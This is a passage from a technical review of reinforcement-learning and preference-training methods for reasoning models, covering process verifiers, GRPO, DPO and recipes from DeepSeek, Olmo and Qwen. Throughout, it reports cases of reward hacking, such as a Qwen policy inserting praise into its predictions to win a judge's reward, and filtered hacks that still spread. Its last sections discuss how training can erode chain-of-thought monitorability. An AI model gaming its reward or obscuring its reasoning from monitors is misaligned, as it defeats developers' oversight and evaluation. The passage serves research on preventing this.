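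This same summed return caused Cheng and colleagues' runs to collapse, so the switch, or *gate*, is important. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average scores across six mathematics tests show how much.

| Training | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0 |
| The same, but only when every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
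| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Adding the gate made even the crude product of step scores work as a reward. In total, VeriGate beats GRPO by 3.0 points here, with about two thirds of that from AMC questions, and by 1.6 points on a 7-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of the 3-point gain without a process verifier. Agrawal and colleagues report headline gains of 20% and 12%, which are averages of relative improvements.

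As a side effect, the gate relies on the process reward model for the hardest questions, where the model's scores are least reliable. Those scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but poorly on a harder set. These questions aren't rare. The smaller model produced no right answer for 46% of MATH questions before training, and for 40% after a pass of GRPO.

Agrawal and colleagues check for reward hacking with a second process reward model that was not used in training. The policy trained directly on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from its training verifier and 0.03 from the second model. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, a much smaller gap. But both policies got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so on these questions VeriGate's higher score from the second model had not yet led to more solutions.

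They also prove that the advantages stay the same if training shifts or rescales all the returns for a question together, so a policy can't gain reward that way. It can still gain from an exploit that raises some rollouts' scores more than others'. Zhao and colleagues' normalised turn scores are also unaffected by shifting or rescaling them together, and their policy still learned to overuse its tools.

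### Checking recorded artifacts

Flattery has no effect on a fixed rule, although a policy may find gaps in one. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search, write code and inspect images, and uses rules to check the *artifacts* they leave behind, such as an equation, a quotation with its source, or a version of a program with its test results. The rules test whether the equation holds, whether the quotation appears in the source and whether the program passes the tests when rerun. In the train example, such a rule would catch "50 plus 35 is 75" without a model judging it.

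The reward for turn $t$ of $T$ is

$$r_t=w\,\mathbf 1\{t=T\}\,E+(1-w)\,p_t$$

where $E$ is the score for the final answer and $p_t$ is the weighted score of the checks on that turn. The weights of all the checks add up to at most 1, so extra turns can't raise the process reward without limit. For the first 50 updates $w$ is 1, which means outcome reward alone. After that, each group of rollouts gets a random $w$ between 0 and 1. When every answer in a group is right, the checks can still separate the rollouts, which neither PROF nor VeriGate attempts.

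With Qwen3.5-4B, the average over five tests was 45.0% for GRPO, 46.4% for GRPO with a language model judging the steps, and 48.0% for GRPO with the fixed checks. With the 9B version, the checks raised the average from 51.4% to 53.7%. Some of the gain comes from the two AIME sets, which are too small to trust, but scores on HotpotQA, a much larger set of questions that require combining facts, rose by 2.5 and 3.5 points on the two models. The language-model judge scored higher than the fixed checks only on visual mathematics, where a rule can confirm that the agent cropped the image as it claimed but not that it understood the picture.

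An equation can pass a rule-based check and still be irrelevant to the problem. Xu and colleagues tested process reward alone by training on HotpotQA with annotated evidence, a more reliable source of reward than their own checks. Even this signal, which is hard to game, was a poor substitute for outcome reward. Accuracy was 47.3%, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%, while outcome reward reached 57.7% and the two together reached 61.4%.

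Their schedule starts with outcome reward and adds process reward later, the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' schedule. Both schedules beat outcome-only training. Reward from a model's judgement may need to stop early, before the policy learns the model's weaknesses, while fixed rules can stay in use for longer. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents worked over short horizons, so the checks haven't been tested on the long rollouts on which the video editor failed.

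*GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate verifier. It scores each segment of a trace by how much the segment raises the policy's own probability of the correct answer. These changes add up to the difference between the first probability and the last, so splitting a segment creates no extra reward. Compared with GRPO, average accuracy rose by 2.6 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with traces 11% shorter, and by 1.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, with traces 14% shorter. Like SSPO's step values, these scores can reward a faulty step if it makes the correct answer more likely.

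### Whether selection avoids the problem or slows it

Preference training uses a verifier to choose samples, roughly as PROF does. Other work on reward hacking suggests that selecting samples can help. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing hacked examples from the supervised data before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout the run. This preserved performance on the real task about as well as penalising hacks during training did. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) likewise reports better true performance after filtering out traces flagged by a detector. Both methods depend on recognising hacks, and the filter in *Countdown-Code* uses the true reward to do so.

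Recognizing hacks may not be enough to prevent them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes runs in which a filter with perfect labels removed every rollout labeled as a hack, yet hacking still broke out in 4 of 10 seeds. The policy was never penalized for the hack itself, and the labels covered only successful hacks in responses that didn't also solve the task. Failed attempts, and attempts alongside a real solution, passed the filter and became more common.

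A preference pair does supply that penalty. PROF only leaves out the contradictory train rollout, while a DPO pair would train the model against it. But when the verifier ranks a pair wrongly, DPO trains the model against the better rollout.

How far a mistake spreads then depends on the number of rounds. Suppose one right answer in a thousand contains a trick that the verifier always scores highly. If each round keeps the better-scoring half and the model learns to reproduce that half exactly, the trick's share doubles every round and passes 50% after nine. If each round instead keeps the best of 25 responses, the share reaches 46% after two. Real training is less exact than this, but for the same reason, one round of selection can look safe when ten would not be. VerIPO may be a mild example, since its traces kept getting longer after consistent accuracy had stopped rising.

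Training on a single fixed set of pairs also limits the problem, because the verifier never scores new responses and the policy can learn only from tricks already in the samples. This protection is lost when the model writes new responses for each round, which it must do to get the accuracy gains that Pang and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues found. Iterative preference training therefore optimises against the verifier much as using the verifier as a reward does, but in fewer, larger rounds.

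Requiring the chosen response to have a correct answer matters more as a safeguard than whether training uses pairs or rewards. PROF applies this rule, as does VerIPO for its main pairs. A policy trained on such pairs can't gain by writing "Happy Birthday." or by grading itself on another problem, at least while the answer checker works. It can still learn to pad its responses or to reason in a style that the verifier overrates. Pairs lack this safeguard when they come from a checker that has no access to the answer, as in VeriCoT.

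PROF trains with GRPO on the samples it selects, so its advantage over adding scores to the reward is only indirect evidence for DPO. None of the process-reward experiments described here included a DPO run with the same verifier. Agrawal and colleagues' cross-check would be a practical precaution for iterative preference training. A second verifier that plays no part in choosing the pairs would score each round's responses, and training would stop when its scores diverge from the first verifier's.

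## What developers of large models report

Companies that train the largest reasoning models publish few controlled comparisons, but their technical papers describe which methods they kept after trying others, and sometimes explain why. Most of their training recipes rely on GRPO or a close variant. When they use preference pairs, it is usually as a supplement.

### Why DeepSeek left out process rewards

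DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers checked its answers with rules and used no neural reward model for answers or steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, which also appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, they explain that neural reward models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining such models also takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. The developers ignored the steps partly because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning limit what a model can discover. They express the same worry about the usual sequence of supervised training followed by PPO or DPO.

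They did try process reward models early in the project, and they list three obstacles:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it adds to the cost.

"Inevitably" is probably too strong, since in PURE, supplying the correct answers to a tenth of the questions was enough to prevent one such collapse. The obstacles also don't all apply equally to preference pairs. A verifier that compares whole traces needs no definition of a step, but it still has to tell good reasoning from bad. DeepSeek's researchers found that process reward models were good at picking the best of several responses, which is roughly what a verifier does when it builds pairs. But in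 large-scale reinforcement learning, they found the models' benefit small compared with the extra computation. They give no figures for these trials, and they say their failures don't prove the approach can't work.

Because DeepSeek relied on checking answers, it also left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine. It included 26,000 mathematics questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, although multiple-choice questions are easier to get right with faulty reasoning.

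The paper reports some instability too. Early runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced longer, more repetitive responses and no meaningful gain on AIME, while larger models improved substantially. A later 7-billion-parameter model did improve, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. Still, most experiments with preference pairs used models of about that size, and their results may not apply to much larger models.

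DeepSeek loosened two of GRPO's constraints for its large models. It replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, because a policy can move far from a fixed reference over thousands of updates. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, it set the clip range $\varepsilon$ to 10, so clipping limits the update only when a probability ratio for a good rollout exceeds 11.

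### Repairing unreadable traces

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. These problems differ from inconsistency, because a bilingual trace can still lead to the answer given. An answer checker detects neither these problems nor inconsistency.

To repair it in DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the model to imitate a few thousand examples. They sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, used these as a guide for rewriting more. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the solutions that follow the traces, with instructions to stay consistent with the trace and add no new conclusions. The model could therefore learn consistency by imitation before it was trained with any reward.

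The next stage, reinforcement learning, added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

DeepSeek then collected about 600,000 reasoning samples for another round of imitation. It discarded samples with wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some questions, DeepSeek-V3 judged the response against a reference, with a prompt that required agreement "in both reasoning process and final conclusion". The model's judgement of reasoning helped select training examples but did not supply a reward, much like the filtering in PROF. DeepSeek finished training the model with a second reinforcement-learning stage.

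| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 53.6 |
| Imitating readable traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 77.0 |
| First reinforcement-learning stage | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| Imitating the larger collection | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 75.6 |
| Second reinforcement-learning stage (R1) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 92.3 |

The first stage lowered the AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later stages recovered the AIME loss, but R1 still finished 9 points below R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition, and 4 points below on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Making the output more readable may have weakened the model's reasoning somewhat, but the stages also changed the data and the rewards, so the table doesn't isolate that effect.

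The developers used preference pairs only in the last stage, to train a reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two responses in each pair four times, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses across the dataset. VerIPO lacks this precaution and uses the longest qualifying trace as the chosen response. Even so, the developers used the preference-based reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. In their example, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

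The helpfulness model scores only the final summary so that it interferes less with the reasoning. A separate harmlessness model scores the whole response, including the reasoning trace.

DeepSeek also reports strong evidence for imitation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate R1's responses scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

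### A verifier for written proofs

By November 2025, DeepSeek was training a model on proofs, which it had earlier left out. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a correct final answer is an unreliable sign of correct reasoning, and that many proof problems have no final answer to check. They therefore trained a language model to find faults in a proof and score it 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).

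Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. This repeated the weakness of outcome-only training, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while describing errors that weren't there. The researchers added a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. When they included its assessment in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. The meta-verifier itself measured that rise, so some of it may reflect the verifier learning to produce what the meta-verifier rates highly.

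The proof-writing model then trained with GRPO. It wrote a proof followed by an assessment of its own work, and its reward was

$$R=R_{\mathrm{format}}\,\big(0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m\big)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof that the model presents as perfect earns nothing. If the model accurately identifies the flaw, it earns 0.24, and a rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

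As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier in each iteration. To label new proofs, they ran the verifier many times and used meta-verification to confirm the faults it reported. If one run has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent runs have a 99.9% chance of finding it. Runs of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the true figure is lower. In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgement.

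Mathematicians assessed the model's best proofs and credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120. These results also depended on a large search at test time, which began with 64 proofs per problem and refined them for up to 16 rounds.

DeepSeek had changed only part of its position. It now accepted the burden of retraining a learned verifier, which it had earlier given as a reason to avoid one. But the verifier scores a finished proof as a whole, not individual steps in the trace that precedes it. Developers can therefore check reasoning without judging the trace by having the model write out its argument as part of the answer and checking that argument.

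### Recipes from late 2025 and 2026

*Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives DPO the most prominent place. Its reasoning models first learn to imitate long reasoning traces, then train with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning, using an extended version of GRPO. Each preference pair contains one response and a clearly worse one. The developers report gains at all three stages, and reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after imitation. This is the best evidence from a large-scale recipe that preference training prepares a model for reinforcement learning, although the models trained with DPO also had an extra stage of training.

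*Olmo 3*'s approach follows the "delta learning" hypothesis, which holds that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is very good. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested this on reasoning, using one set of response pairs from DeepSeek-R1 and another from the much weaker s1-7B. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses helped when they came from R1 but did harm when they came from s1-7B. DPO improved the model by a similar amount with either set. It may therefore be enough for a verifier to reliably rank the better of two traces first, even if neither is excellent.

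Moonshot used DPO for a narrower purpose in Kimi k1.5, to shorten traces. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline without DPO. The developers train separate specialist models by supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then combine them by *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model writes responses and learns from the specialists' probabilities for that text. Distillation replaces the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the previous version.

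For tasks that rules can't check, DeepSeek has also dropped reward models that output only a number. The policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust" but gives no figures. A policy that judges itself needs an independent check, since Nikazad and Ramanujan's small models caught a smaller share of their own errors after preference training. DeepSeek says the policy judges "trajectories" but doesn't specify whether these include the reasoning trace. Training does penalize trace length directly, with different penalties for different levels of reasoning effort.

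*DeepSeek-V4* describes instability during pretraining, so it provides little evidence on whether DPO is more stable than GRPO. The loss spiked repeatedly, and returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. Two changes to the network's computation stopped the spikes, but the developers don't fully understand why they worked.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is more informative about instability in reinforcement learning. Its models predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will display after a command. A judge model scores each prediction on five qualities, for a total between 5 and 25. Training uses GSPO.

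The first runs collapsed quickly. The team had turned each recorded session into several training samples that shared a long opening, and training became stable when they took only one sample per session. The reward was not the cause, so switching to preference pairs would not necessarily have helped.

The policy also learned to hack the reward by inserting praise into its predictions, such as a statement that an operation had succeeded with every field correct, which the judge rewarded. For some of the data, the developers added a rule-based check that scores 0 or 25, and combined it with the judge's score in a ratio of 1 to 9. If they used a simple weighted average, a prediction that the judge rates 25 but that fails the check would get 22.5, while one that the judge rates 20 and that passes would get only 20.5. The check would then correct small errors by the judge but not large ones.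 The developers also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the right output is predictable, and hid the policy's reasoning from it.

They also tried pairwise judgement. The judge saw the current policy's prediction, the initial model's prediction and the true output, and chose the prediction closer to the truth. Training converged slowly because the judge's choices became unstable when both predictions were plausible. Each choice served as a 0-or-1 reward rather than as a preference pair for DPO, but such unstable choices would cause trouble for DPO as well.

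### Many changes at once

Developers design these recipes to produce a good model, not to measure the effect of each change. DeepSeek changed the architecture, the pretraining data and the final stage of training between its previous version and *DeepSeek-V4*, so the new model's scores can't show the separate effect of replacing mixed reinforcement learning. The Qwen team describes its comparison of reward designs mostly in words. DeepSeek tested its language reward separately, but on a 7-billion-parameter model rather than R1.

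Companies may also keep a successful method secret or not mention one that failed, so the absence of DPO from a published recipe is weak evidence that it didn't work. This selective disclosure makes DeepSeek's list of unsuccessful attempts useful even without numbers. *Olmo 3* is easier to test because its developers release their data and methods. *Decomposing the Delta* shows how outsiders can examine one part of such a recipe.

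### The case for leaving traces alone

Some researchers at these companies have another reason to avoid rewarding traces. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose supervising AI systems by having a second program read their traces and flag signs of harmful intent. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic co-wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

The developers argue that a model can do only a limited number of sequential operations before it writes the next token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text, or trace, which serves as working memory. Models learn from human writing, so by default people can understand the trace. Outcome-only training rewards a trace only for leading to a good answer, which puts little pressure on the model to make the trace look acceptable. Training on the trace itself can make it a less reliable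 guide to the model's reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues count rewards for shorter traces, valid steps or a particular style as direct pressure. DeepSeek's language reward, harmlessness score and length penalties all meet that standard. Preference pairs also meet it when a verifier selects them by reading the traces, because the verifier's criteria determine which traces become more probable.

VerIPO's pairs that correct only the answer put less pressure on the trace, because both responses in a pair have the same trace. They can't correct a faulty trace, but they look like the safest way to improve consistency for a developer who also wants to monitor traces.

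Several developers already score the text that follows the reasoning trace. R1's helpfulness model scores the summary, the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* scores the proof, and the Qwen judge is not given the policy's reasoning. This reduces the training pressure on the trace but does not remove it, because the same parameters produce the trace and the answer.

Leaving traces alone doesn't guarantee that they stay readable. Korbak and colleagues warn that large amounts of outcome-only training could make traces drift away from ordinary language, and R1-Zero's mixing of languages was a mild case. They recommend that developers measure how well monitors can use the traces, publish the results and weigh them in training decisions. They don't ask for a ban on process supervision, and they think a developer might reasonably use it if it made a model much safer and monitoring only slightly less effective.

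### Training traces to be easier to check

Some training on traces may help monitors. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, who work at universities and at Qualcomm's research division, describe protecting traces from direct pressure as current practice and propose adding a stage that makes them more informative. For a question $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_1,\dots,z_n$ with outputs $o_1,\dots,o_n$, and each trace earns

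$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right]$$

The reward is high if the trace makes its own output much more probable than the other traces do. In the train example, suppose the model answers 16:25 with 95% probability after the four traces that reach 16:25 and with 5% probability after the four that reach 16:15, for an average of 50%. Before division by the answer's length, a sound rollout receives $\log(0.95/0.5)=0.64$ and the contradictory one $\log(0.05/0.5)=-2.30$. If the model answers 16:25 with the same probability after every trace, that answer receives zero reward, because the trace adds no information. GRPO-CARE's bonus could reward such traces. A wrong but consistent trace also receives 0.64, so the reward encourages informative reasoning whether or not it is correct.

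The training concentrates on the least informative traces and limits how much the model's answers to a given trace can change. The researchers measured the effect using two qualities from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the trace, and *coverage* is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. A judge model scored each from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined the two into one monitorability score.

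Before applying their method, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter traces, which lowered its score on GPQA Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48.

| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered (%) | Token savings kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3 | 80.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4 | 82.2 |
| AIME | 23.6 | 72.5 |

The model regained part of what it had lost and remained much more concise than the original. The absolute changes are small, and the model recovered only about 0.18 points on the four-point scale on GPQA Diamond. Yu and colleagues' sufficiency reward also made traces more useful to a second reader, so this experiment isn't the only evidence for the idea.

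The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, which reduces the risk that the model learns to satisfy one particular judge. But preference pairs from a process verifier train the model on one judge's verdicts, so these results don't show that such pairs are harmless. A developer who uses the pairs could have an independent judge score coverage and legibility before and after each round.
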